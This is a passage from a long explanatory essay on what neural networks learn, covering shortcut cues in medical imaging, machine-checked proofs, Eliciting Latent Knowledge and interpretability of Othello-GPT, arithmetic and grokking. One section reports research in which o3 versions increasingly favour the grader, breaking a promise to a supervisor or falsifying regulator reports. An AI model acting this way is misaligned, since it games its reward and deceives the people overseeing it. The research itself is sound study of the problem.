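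*Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) tested its network on photographs from a source absent from the training data, which neither earlier study had done. Clinicians built the network without writing code, using a Google service that designs and trains networks automatically. The abstract gives 84,743 as the number of UK Biobank photographs used for training, but the tables give that as the number of patients and 173,819 as the number of photographs. On other UK Biobank patients, the network had an AUC of 0.93 and was right 86.5% of the time. On 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, which used a different camera and had many more patients with eye disease, its accuracy fell to 78.6%. Always answering "female" would have been right for 54% of the Moorfields photographs.

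Disease of the fovea, the small pit at the centre of the retina that gives the sharpest vision, probably accounts for most of the fall in accuracy. The network was right 85.4% of the time on the 144 Moorfields photographs without foveal disease, nearly as often as on the UK Biobank, but only 69.4% of the time on the 108 with it. Korot and colleagues take this as a sign that the network depends on the fovea, which is plausible, but eyes with a diseased fovea may be unusual in other ways too.

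Their network also got 77% right on 714 photographs that specialists had rejected as too poor to use, so the cue is evidently present even in pictures where doctors can hardly see the anatomy. In one test photograph, the patient's recorded sex differed from their genetic sex. The network's answer matched the genetic sex but was counted as a mistake because it was scored against the recorded sex. One case is weak evidence, but it suggests that outcome labels contain errors too.

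Berk, Ozturan and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from few examples*, reached an AUC of up to 0.72 with only about 2,500 photographs, most of them from Vancouver or from a separate public collection, and some of their networks carried over from one source to the other. With this many groups and cameras, the retina almost certainly does differ between the sexes in some way that a network can learn. Nobody can say in full what the difference is. Yamashita and colleagues measured 42 features of the retina by semi-automatic methods, including vessel angles and colours, and a simple statistical model using all of them reached an AUC of about 0.80. They describe the features behind the networks' better results as elusive. (Researchers have also tried to turn some of these features into cues for people, with modest success.)

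### Telling race from an X-ray

Radiologists generally believed that they could not tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On three large collections of chest X-rays, the AUC for recognising Black patients was between 0.94 and 0.99. When they trained a network on one collection and tested it on another, the AUC was still between 0.96 and 0.98. Networks could also predict race, less well, from mammograms, chest CT scans, and X-rays of hands and necks.

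The researchers treat race as a social category and not a biological one, which makes the result harder to explain. They tried to account for it with things that differ on average between groups, by asking how well each would predict race without the image:

| What the classifier had to go on | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.94–0.99 |
| Body-mass index | 0.52–0.55 |
| The patient's diagnoses | 0.57–0.61 |
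| Age, sex, diagnoses and build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| Mammogram | 0.78–0.81 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |

None of these is nearly as predictive as the image. One experiment does suggest that disease plays a larger role, since the AUC fell to 0.75 when the network was trained on data in which the groups had the same distribution of diseases. But among patients whose X-rays showed no disease, the network trained without this matching did as well as it did overall.

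Gichoya and colleagues then damaged the images. The networks still performed well when the broad shapes were filtered out, leaving only texture so fine that the team's radiologists could not tell the picture was an X-ray. Blurring and added noise lowered the AUC, but it stayed above 0.5, the level of chance. The networks did slightly better than chance even on images shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels. In most cases, they did nearly as well with one-ninth of the image as with the whole.

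A cue that is present throughout an image, whatever the body part, may have more to do with how the image was made than with the body. *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (Burns, Zaiman and colleagues, 2023) found that a count of how many pixels have each shade of grey is enough to predict race to some extent. This count leaves out the layout of the body, and it could reflect the patient's tissue, the machine's settings or the software that processed the picture. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) found that the way hospitals take and process the images affects the predictions. Correcting for this also reduced the known tendency of diagnostic systems to miss disease more often in some groups of patients.

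The settings seem to be a partial cause at most. Gichoya and colleagues got similar results when they restricted the data to one machine or one hospital, and in two of their collections every patient went through the same process in the same place. The answer may also vary with the type of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks trained on heart ultrasound videos could predict age and sex, including at other institutions. Their predictions of race were weaker, did not carry over well, and seemed to rely on other characteristics that differ between groups of patients.

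The researchers deliberately trained the networks to predict sex and race. The worry for medicine is that a network trained to find disease could also learn to recognise race, and that this could influence its diagnoses. Its trainers would see only the diagnoses, and might have no reason to suspect that race had influenced them.

### Proofs that machines can check

In mathematics, by contrast, a system's output can contain its whole justification. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for roughly 90 years nobody knew whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* showed that it can. In the solution, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. A vortex forms, spirals inwards and stretches out, speeding up as it shrinks while its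 energy stays finite.

OpenAI published the proof both as ordinary mathematics and in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. A person still has to confirm that the Lean version states the right problem. After that, any argument that passes the check is a proof, regardless of how the system found it or whether its trainers would have approved of the method. The retina network's answers can't be checked this way, because it gives no argument for them. If a new patient has no record, there is nothing to check the answer against.

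How the agents found the proof may be harder to understand than the proof itself. OpenAI ran on the order of 10,000 AI agents at once, which exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) over 88 hours. Its researchers helped steer the agents by giving them a solution that other agents had just found to a related problem, and by passing the most useful ideas from one group to another. The messages are a partial record of the search, but a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 700 years to read that much text. Even reading all of it may not be enough to know why the agents tried this vortex rather than another.

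In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* included a theorem about quantum games that goes further than one Henry Yuen proved in 2016. OpenAI supplied a Lean proof and a model's narration of its thinking. Willison (2026) describes the narration as a reconstruction from unpublished reasoning. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) presumed that the proof was correct and thought he might check the calculations in an afternoon. But he could not find, even in the narration, an explanation of why anyone would have thought of this approach. It jumped from the problem to a key construction by what he called "a leap of intuition".

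A complete statement can also be unreadable. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that in November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician, working with the company's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that runs to 17 million lines of Lean. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that something people cannot understand should not count as a proof. This dispute is about what mathematicians want from a proof and casts no doubt on whether the theorem is true.

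### Right answers from the wrong cue

Most skills can't be verified with a proof checker, so the trainer has to use the system's behavior to judge what it learned. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes a well-known case, a classifier studied by Zech and colleagues (2018) that predicted pneumonia partly by learning where each chest X-ray came from. Researchers found the same problem in systems for detecting COVID-19.

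It is easy to see why training would reward this. Suppose a trainer pools 1,000 X-rays from a hospital where 30% of patients have pneumonia with 1,000 from a hospital where 2% do. A network that recognises the hospital, and knows nothing about lungs, can give every image from the first hospital a high score and every image from the second a low one. Of the 320 patients with pneumonia, 300 are at the first hospital. Of the 1,680 without it, 980 are at the second. So the AUC is

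(300/320 × 980/1,680) + ½ × (300/320 × 700/1,680 + 20/320 × 980/1,680) ≈ 0.76

The first term is the chance that a patient with pneumonia gets the higher score, and the second is half the chance of a tie. Within either hospital, the network would have an AUC of exactly 0.5, although its AUC of 0.76 across both might look promising in medicine.

If the hospital is easier to recognise in an X-ray than disease in the lungs, and recognising it improves the network's score, training will strengthen that cue. The network will usually end up combining it with some real signs of disease. More X-rays from the same two hospitals will not expose the problem, because the shortcut works on them too.

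Testing at a new hospital exposes this shortcut, and Korot and colleagues ran such a test at Moorfields. But a new site only helps if the shortcut fails there. If every hospital X-rayed its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, a network that recognised portable X-rays would score well at all of them. Gichoya and colleagues' high scores across hospitals rule out cues peculiar to one hospital, but not cues from a practice that hospitals share.

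Another check is to alter the input and see whether the answer changes. Dieck and colleagues moved a grey square across each of 120 retinal photographs and recorded how the network's score changed. Covering the area around the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye) had a strong effect in about 80% of the photographs, and covering the centre of the retina did in about half. This test shows which areas affect the score, but not which features within them are responsible. It can also miss cues that appear in more than one place. Gichoya and colleagues could remove any one-ninth of a chest X-ray with little effect on the prediction, but one-ninth alone was usually enough to make it. If a network could use the same cue in nine places, covering each in turn would suggest that none of them mattered.

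Heat maps meant to show what a network attends to also have problems. Poplin and colleagues made theirs with smaller, weaker networks than the ones that scored 0.97. For predictions of sex, their 2017 paper reports that the maps mostly highlighted the optic disc, but Korot and colleagues quote the later journal version as saying that doctors repeatedly noticed the macula, the area around the fovea. Looking inside the network that made the prediction gives better evidence, and a later section explains how researchers do this.

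Trainers can also hold back difficult cases in which the intended skill and the suspected shortcut give different answers. Langosco and colleagues (2022) describe a game-playing system that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. The two habits look the same until the coin is moved away from the right. The Turner syndrome photographs provided a similar test of the chromosome theory. Such cases can be decisive, but someone has to think of the shortcut first and then find correctly labeled cases that break it. Correct labels are the hardest part to get when no person has the skill and no record confirms the answers.

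### When the shortcut is to agree with the judge

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, describes an extreme form of the problem. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, has learned to forecast what the vault's cameras will show after any sequence of actions, and people watch the forecast to judge the result. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The forecast video looks fine. The predictor may well contain the information that the diamond is gone, since it had to predict the thief's actions to forecast the video, but people see only the video.

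The obvious remedy is to train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal activations. Its trainers ask, "Is the diamond in the vault?" in many situations where they can judge the answer, and reward correct responses. This could produce a truthful reporter, which translates what the predictor has represented about the diamond into an answer, or one that works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer.

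| Situation | Truthful reporter | Reporter that predicts human belief | Human's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond gone, camera shows it gone | No | No | No |
| Diamond gone, picture in front of camera | No | Yes | Yes |

If the trainers use only situations like those in the top two rows, the reporters get the same score, so training does not favour the truthful one. If they accidentally include a case like the bottom row, the truthful reporter gets a lower score for being right. The trainers can't identify such cases and correct the labels, because the cases look normal to them.

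One could give the people better tools, so that they notice the picture. This helps with that trick, but a reporter that predicts what people with better tools would believe still does as well as the truthful one wherever they can check, and it fails on the first trick that gets past them. One could also prefer the simpler reporter, in the hope that telling the truth is simpler than imitating a person's mistakes. The authors reply that this depends on how the predictor represents the world. If it does so in terms very unlike human ones, translating them may be more complicated than imitating a person. They wanted a method that works even in the worst case, so they rejected a proposal if they could describe a case in which it fails. In practice, the true answer may often be easy to draw out, and the weak-to-strong experiments give this less pessimistic view some support on tasks where people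 can check the result.

The vault is a thought experiment, but language models trained by reinforcement learning are already scored by a grader, usually an automated process, and they might learn to satisfy it rather than do what their developers want. A model that does what its developers want and a model that does what it predicts the grader will reward behave identically whenever both goals lead to the same action. Neither training nor testing on such cases can distinguish the two models.

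*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes changing what a model believed about the grader and checking whether its behaviour followed. The researchers didn't simply write the grader's wishes into the prompt, because a model may not believe them or may recognise a test. In one test, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

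The researchers used a language model to write thousands of fake articles, memos and transcripts about an imaginary world, then trained the model they were testing on them. In one version of the world, the grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code and users prefer single ones. They trained a second copy of the model on documents with these preferences reversed. These documents describe what each party likes but never what AI models do, so the model has no behaviour to imitate. The documents have to include both preferences because a model trained only on the grader's preference for double quotation marks might infer that users like them too, and choose them for the users' sake.

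The measurement is the difference between the two copies:

gap = logit(rate when the grader prefers the behaviour) − logit(rate when the other party does)

Here logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where rates can change little. A positive gap means the behaviour follows the grader.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each version, covering three points of coding style and all six pairings of four parties (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law), each both ways round. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew as reinforcement learning went on. Gaps between the other parties stayed flat or changed much less, so the model had not just become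 more responsive to documents about anybody's wishes. The growth was clearest on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two.

Another experiment tested a more important behavior, honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then choose between breaking the promise and failing the task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the opposite.

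| Version of o3 | Broke promise when the grader wanted the task done | Broke promise when the grader wanted honesty | Gap in percentage points | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.75 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The 87% was close to the late version's rate before it had read any documents. Learning that the grader wanted honesty changed the model's behaviour, even though in the same documents OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports to a regulator, gave a similar pattern.

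The researchers tested the method on models whose loyalties they had chosen. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On the other three sets of tasks, it wrongly showed the user-pleasing version leaning slightly towards the grader. The researchers blame that version's training, and they may be right, but the error makes small gaps hard to interpret. The result was stronger for models that another group, Redwood Research, had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one point of coding style, the average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15.

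This is good evidence that the late version of o3 gave more weight to the grader than the early one did, at least on these tasks. Højmark and colleagues checked whether it had simply absorbed the documents better or reasoned for longer, and neither explained the change. However, the evidence comes from one training run of one model, the tasks were mostly short, and the versions tested were not the o3 that OpenAI released. Future models may also detect planted beliefs. And the method compares only the parties the researchers included, so it could miss a model that follows something else, such as OpenAI's published rules for its behaviour.

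## Does a trained network contain a rule?

The tests in the previous section rely on cases where two explanations of a system's behaviour predict different answers, such as a game in which the coin is no longer on the right. Such a test can rule out an explanation, but many others will still match everything the system has done, and perhaps none of them describes what happens inside it. For example, a network might sort every chick exactly as the convexity rule predicts, yet contain nothing that measures convexity.

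The philosopher W. V. Quine (1970) described this as the difference between fitting a rule and being guided by it. Behaviour fits a rule if the rule describes it correctly, as the planets' motion fits the law of gravity. A rule guides behaviour only if it is among the causes of that behaviour, like a recipe that a cook is reading. The linguist Noam Chomsky had proposed a middle case, in which grammatical rules guide speakers who cannot state them. Quine replied that two different grammars can allow exactly the same sentences. A speaker's behaviour then fits both, and if the speaker can't state either, it is unclear what would make one of them the one that guides the speaker.

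Trained networks raise the same problem. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, gives the example of a network that correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its answers may fit equally well with the rule that cats have pointy ears and the rule that cats have slitted pupils. A picture of a dog with slitted pupils would distinguish the two rules, but it wouldn't show what in the network causes the answer.

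### Plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke pushed the problem further. Imagine someone who has added many numbers, but never any as large as 57. Kripke defines an odd operation called quus:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

Every sum this person has ever done fits both plus and quus. They answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57. A sceptic replies that the person has always meant quus by "plus", so to be consistent they should say 5. Kripke asks what fact about the person could prove the sceptic wrong.

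They might remember being taught to count out two heaps and then count them together, but the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. They might point out that they are disposed to say 125. But people are also disposed to make certain mistakes, which nobody regards as part of the rule, and some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime.

We can at least look inside a network. One neuron can add two positive numbers if both its weights are 1 and its constant is 0. Suppose a second network has the same neuron and an extra one, which receives only the first number, with a weight of 1 and a constant of −56. The extra neuron feeds into the adding neuron with a weight of −1,000. Its activation is zero whenever the first number is 56 or less, so the two networks agree on all those sums. For 68 + 57, the first network outputs 125. In the second, the extra neuron's activation is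 12, so the total is 125 − 12,000 and the output is 0. The difference is visible in the weights, even though no test with a first number of 56 or less would reveal it.

Knowing the mechanism is enough to predict and explain each network's answers, but it doesn't settle everything Kripke asked. Every real machine stops matching addition somewhere, when the numbers get too big or a part breaks. Kripke observed that we call this a malfunction because the designer meant the machine to add, but nobody wrote an addition program for a trained network. We can work out from its weights exactly how it gets a large sum wrong, but not whether it is adding badly or following a stranger rule correctly, because that depends on what people wanted from it.

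### The fight over the past tense

By the 1980s, psychologists were arguing about a real network. Children learning English often say "went" at first, then "goed", and eventually "went" again. Many linguists took "goed" as a sign that the child had discovered the rule "add -ed" and was applying it too widely.

David Rumelhart and James McClelland (1986) trained a network to turn the sound of a verb into the sound of its past tense. The network had no explicit rule and used the same weights for regular and irregular verbs. After training on 420 verbs, it produced correct past tenses for most of the regular verbs it had never seen. During training, it also went through a phase of making mistakes like those children make. Their best point was that one mechanism could explain both the regular pattern and the partial patterns among the exceptions, such as *sing–sang* and *ring–rang*. A rule plus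 a list of exceptions doesn't explain why the exceptions share these patterns.

The best point in Steven Pinker and Alan Prince's long reply (1988) was that "add -ed" applies to any new verb, whatever it sounds like, while the network relied on resemblance to verbs it had already seen. It failed on about a third of the new regular verbs, and its past tense of "mail" was "membled". Sound also isn't enough to determine a verb's past tense, since a bell *rang* but soldiers *ringed* a city. Pinker and Prince also objected to how the network was made to go through its childlike phase. Rumelhart and McClelland had started with ten verbs, eight of them irregular, and then suddenly added 410 more, most of them regular, whereas the speech children hear doesn't change so abruptly.

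Some of these criticisms turned out to apply to that network and not to networks in general. Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell (2018) found that a more modern design handled regular verbs almost perfectly. A network that never produces "membled" fits the rule better, but its accuracy doesn't show whether anything inside it plays the part of "add -ed".

### One cause behind many judgements

The philosopher Gareth Evans suggested how to answer Quine, and Martin Davies developed the idea. Evans imagined a tiny language with ten names and ten descriptions, which combine into 100 sentences such as "Ann is tall". One speaker has memorised what each sentence means. Another has learned the 20 parts and how to combine them. Both understand the same sentences, so we cannot tell from their behaviour which speaker is which.

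If the second speaker forgets who Ann is, they can no longer understand any of the ten sentences about Ann, but they still understand the other 90. Nothing would make the first speaker lose those ten together. The second speaker can also learn a new name from one sentence and immediately understand the other nine sentences that use it. On this view, someone tacitly knows a rule if a single cause produces all the judgements that the rule links. Like Polanyi's cyclist, they don't have to be able to state the rule.

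Researchers can test a network for this by finding a part that seems to serve all the linked judgements, then switching it off (known as ablation) or altering it. If those judgements fail together while unrelated ones survive, the network passes the test. The test includes unrelated judgements because cutting the power would also make the linked ones fail together, without showing that they share a rule. A failed test is harder to interpret, since a network with a spare copy of the rule might work as before.

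Davies himself doubted that neural networks could pass. He thought the inputs that a rule links must share some property that sends them all down the same causal path. In a network, the activations for "coffee" differ between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so there may be no such property. Budding argues that this requirement is too strict. Language models give words with similar meanings similar activations, and that similarity may be enough to send them to the same mechanism.

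Budding's main evidence comes from Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022), who edited facts in a language model called GPT-J. They changed weights in one middle layer so that the model completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The model also gave answers consistent with the tower being in Rome when they rephrased the prompt, and the edit left most other facts unchanged. Budding takes this as preliminary evidence that the related answers have a common cause, and so of tacit knowledge in Davies's sense.

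I would be a

 little careful with this evidence, because writing in a new fact is not the same as damaging an old one. An edit might simply override whatever the model used before. Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) found that edits in other layers worked about as well as edits in the layer where Meng's method had located the fact. An edit can therefore succeed without touching the original cause. The location of one tower is also a very small rule, which links different ways of asking the same question.

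### A board inside the network

Othello is a better test case because its rules are short and known. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour.

For *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network, now known as Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. It was a small transformer, the design behind most language models, and its only input was the list of squares played. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorising games can't explain this, because a second network, trained without any games that started with one of the four possible opening moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

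Li and colleagues used probes to test whether the network kept track of the board. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property from a network's activations, in this case whether a square is empty, black or white. A probe with its own layer of neurons got only 1.7% of squares wrong when applied to the network's best layer. The same kind of probe got at least 25% wrong on an untrained network. Linear probes, which can only weight the activations and add them up, always got more than 20% wrong.

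*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that the more powerful probe may have computed the board itself. The probe did badly on the untrained network, whose activations also carry some information about the moves, and this partly answers the worry. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) answers it better with the finding that linear probes work well if they classify discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. Suppose an activation is high when a disc belongs to the player about to move. A high activation then means black on one turn and white on the next, so no fixed weighting of it gives the colour.

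Li and colleagues also altered the activations until the probe's reading of one square changed, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors per position without the change and 0.12 with it. The intervention worked even for boards that no legal game could reach. This is much stronger evidence than the probes alone, because it shows that the network uses its representation of the board to predict moves.

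A network can use the same internal representation of the board for two games. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on a mixture of ordinary Othello and a variant, such as one in which only the outermost two trapped discs flip. Probes trained on one game could be used to alter the network's internal board in the other nearly as well as probes trained on that other game. Some openings are legal in both games but lead to different boards. The researchers could control which game's rules the network applied to these openings by altering activations in its middle layers.

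#### The rules that use the board

A record of the board is different from a rule for playing on it. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) looked for rules in single neurons. For each neuron, a program searched for a short set of yes-or-no questions about the board whose answers would predict the neuron's activation. One neuron might respond when a certain square is empty, the next square along a diagonal is "theirs" and the one after that is "mine". In layer 5, the answers explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

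They then ran a test close to Evans's. For each square, they switched off the neurons that responded to one line of discs that makes a move there legal. As a control, they switched off the same neurons in positions where a different line made the move legal. Away from the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of the targeted positions and 8% of the control positions. The damage was therefore selective, but the move usually kept at least a tenth of its original probability, so the network must have other ways of finding it.

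A person learns the trapping rule once and applies it anywhere on the board. Othello-GPT instead seems to have separate neurons for different squares and directions, so by Evans's standard it tacitly knows many small rules. One reasonable objection is that an electronic adder also repeats the same small circuit for every digit, and nobody says it lacks a rule for addition. A transformer has a fixed number of layers and cannot loop over the board, so it may have to store a copy of the rule for each place. It seems fair to call the copies one rule if one short description generates them all, but not if they are full of gaps and local exceptions.

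*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, November 2026) reports that linear probes on Othello-GPT's activations can distinguish legal from illegal moves. They can also distinguish moves onto occupied squares, moves that trap nothing, and moves that would have been legal for the other player. This shows that the network's activations contain information about each rule, but the researchers have not yet altered that information to test whether the network's moves depend on it.

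### Arithmetic from rules of thumb

Addition has a short rule that children learn in school, and language models can do simple sums without showing any work. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four models do this, including Llama3-8B and GPT-J. They first found the circuit responsible, which is the set of connected parts that carries out the computation. In Llama3-8B, the circuit accounted for 96% of the model's performance by their measure. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers were mainly responsible for producing the answer.

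Most of these neurons followed simple rules of thumb, or heuristics. For 226 − 68, one neuron was active because the answer lay between 150 and 180, and it slightly raised the scores of all the numbers in that range. Several such neurons can together pick out the answer, even if none can alone. Suppose a second neuron raises the scores of numbers ending in 8, and a third raises the scores of numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. If each neuron adds one point, 158 gets three points and every other number gets at most two.

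Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the most important neurons into types like these. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the sums that type should help with fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%. A partial drop like this is expected if several independent heuristics support each answer. The researchers concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general method for arithmetic or a memorised table of answers.

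One of their results doesn't fit easily with the simplest version of this account. Llama3-8B had more matching neurons for the sums it got wrong than for the ones it got right, but those neurons pushed slightly less strongly toward the correct answer. A shortage of heuristics therefore doesn't explain its errors. The researchers also chose the types of heuristic themselves after looking at patterns of activation, and they warn that people tend to impose their own categories on a network.

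Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found something that looks much more like a single method in three models, including GPT-J. The models represented each number as a position along a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100, and the line and circles together form a kind of helix. The models appeared to add two numbers by combining their positions, like turning the hand of a clock. Researchers had earlier found this method in small networks trained on modular addition.

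To test this, they gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the activations for that number with those the helix predicted for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's score by 7.2 points, compared with 8.3 when they used the real activations for the right number. The helix did less well on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so it does not capture everything the model represents about numbers.

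The two accounts may describe the same machinery. If numbers lie on circles and a line, some individual neurons should respond to even numbers and others to numbers within a range. Kantamneni and Tegmark modeled some individual neurons this way. But Nikankin and colleagues regard such repeating patterns as only part of the mechanism. GPT-J also gets about a fifth of two-digit sums wrong, so it does not reliably carry out whatever method it has.

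Work from 2026 has not settled the matter. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) supports the view that models compare quantities using heuristics, but notes that its methods do not identify a unique algorithm and that exact and heuristic calculation may coexist in one model. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) examines whether the same neurons handle plain sums, word problems and computer code. Evans would have wanted to know this too, because a general rule for addition should underlie all three. The earlier evidence it reviews is mixed. One study found that models turn differently worded problems into the same abstract operation before calculating. Another found that a pathway carrying the numbers in plain sums was not enough for word problems or code.

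### Predicting orbits without Newton

Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would go by fitting an ellipse to its path. Isaac Newton's law of gravity explained the ellipse and applied to much else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a network that predicts orbits also learns a law like Newton's.

They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions, even in systems it had not seen. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, which is easy to calculate for anyone who has Newton's law:

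F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them. The network predicted the forces poorly. When a program searched for a formula to match its predictions, it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include r. The same search recovered Newton's law from a model that had been given the true masses, positions and velocities, so the search did not cause the failure.

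Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it uses different laws for different samples. Its poor force predictions are good evidence that it had no readily usable version of Newton's law. The five formulas are weaker evidence that it had five laws of its own, because the search always returns some formula, even for predictions whose errors have no pattern.

They ran a similar test on Othello, training networks further on small invented tasks in which the answer depended only on the board, so two games that reached the same board should get the same answer. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the Othello-trained transformer scored 0.70, and one with no Othello training scored 0.71. The trained networks also tended to confuse different boards that allowed the same next moves. The experiments on Othello-GPT altered the board to test what a network uses to predict moves, whereas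 this test measures what it carries over to a new task. A network could depend on a board to predict moves and still fail to reuse it in a new task, so the two results need not conflict.

#### The reply

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own unrelated starting code. The network therefore had to learn which bins were next to each other, and it did so only roughly. So it could not get distances right, let alone learn a law that depends on them.

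Liu and colleagues gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added some noise during training to stop errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions the network could see:

| Positions visible | How well linear probes read the forces (R²) | How well they read the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

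An R² of 1 means the probe recovers the quantity perfectly. Given a long history of positions, the network seems to fit an ellipse, as Kepler did. Given only two positions, it seems to calculate forces, as Newton did. The Keplerian network also predicted better over long stretches than the Newtonian one.

The Newtonian result is less surprising than it may sound. For a short time step Δt, and a planet of mass 1, the next position is approximately

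2 × (current position) − (previous position) + F × Δt²

A network given only the last two positions has almost nothing left to compute except the force. Liu and colleagues also knew which quantities to look for, and they read the activations without altering them. But their work shows that the failure in 2025 was not a limit on transformers in general, and that a network that has not learned Newton's law may still have learned a compact rule of another kind.

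### What might be inside

For any particular skill, a trained network may contain one compact rule. If it does, a description much shorter than the weights will predict the network's answers to new inputs, and damaging the part that implements the rule will make the network fail in every case the rule covers. The small networks that learned modular addition are the clearest examples.

A trained network may contain many partial rules rather than a single one. This is the best interpretation so far of the evidence on Othello, and it may also be true of arithmetic. Claude, for example, adds small numbers by combining a rough estimate with a separate calculation of the last digit. People can understand each part of such a system, but a full description may be very long, and the system's behaviour on an unusual input will depend on which parts respond to it.

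Alternatively, there may be no rule shorter than the network itself. A network that has memorised a telephone directory has no compact rule for people's numbers, because none exists. Predicting sex from a retinal image could be partly like this if it depends on thousands of weak cues that do not follow a simpler pattern.

This last possibility is hard to establish, since no general procedure can find the shortest description of an arbitrary system. More than half of the layer-5 neurons in Othello-GPT did not fit the short descriptions that Singh and colleagues tried, but those descriptions allowed at most four questions in a row, so they could easily have missed a neuron that depends on five conditions. Similarly, Budding argues that a cause inside a network may have no description in everyday words but still have one in technical terms, including terms nobody has invented yet.

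## What does a fully recovered rule look like?

Probably the best-understood rule in any trained network is the one a small transformer learned for modular addition. The network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the network's method in enough detail to write it as a formula, then tested the formula against the network.

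The network has one attention layer, which combines information from different positions in the input, followed by 512 neurons, with about 226,000 weights in all. Its input is two symbols and an equals sign. Every number has its own arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 5 comes after 4, or even that the symbols stand for numbers. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them, about 3,800, giving it only the right answer to each, and tested it on the rest.

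### Memorising first, generalising later

After about 1,400 passes through the training sums, the network had memorised them but did badly on sums it had never seen. Its scores barely changed for thousands more passes. Then, at around 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the unseen sums climbed to nearly 100%.

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to report this kind of late jump, and gave it its name. In its most striking example, division modulo 97, the network answered the training questions almost perfectly within 1,000 steps but took close to a million to do as well on the rest. The wait gets longer with less training data. For one task, when the network saw 25–30% of the table of answers, taking away one percentage point raised the median wait by 40–50%. For some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y, the jump never came, even when the network trained on 95% of the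 table.

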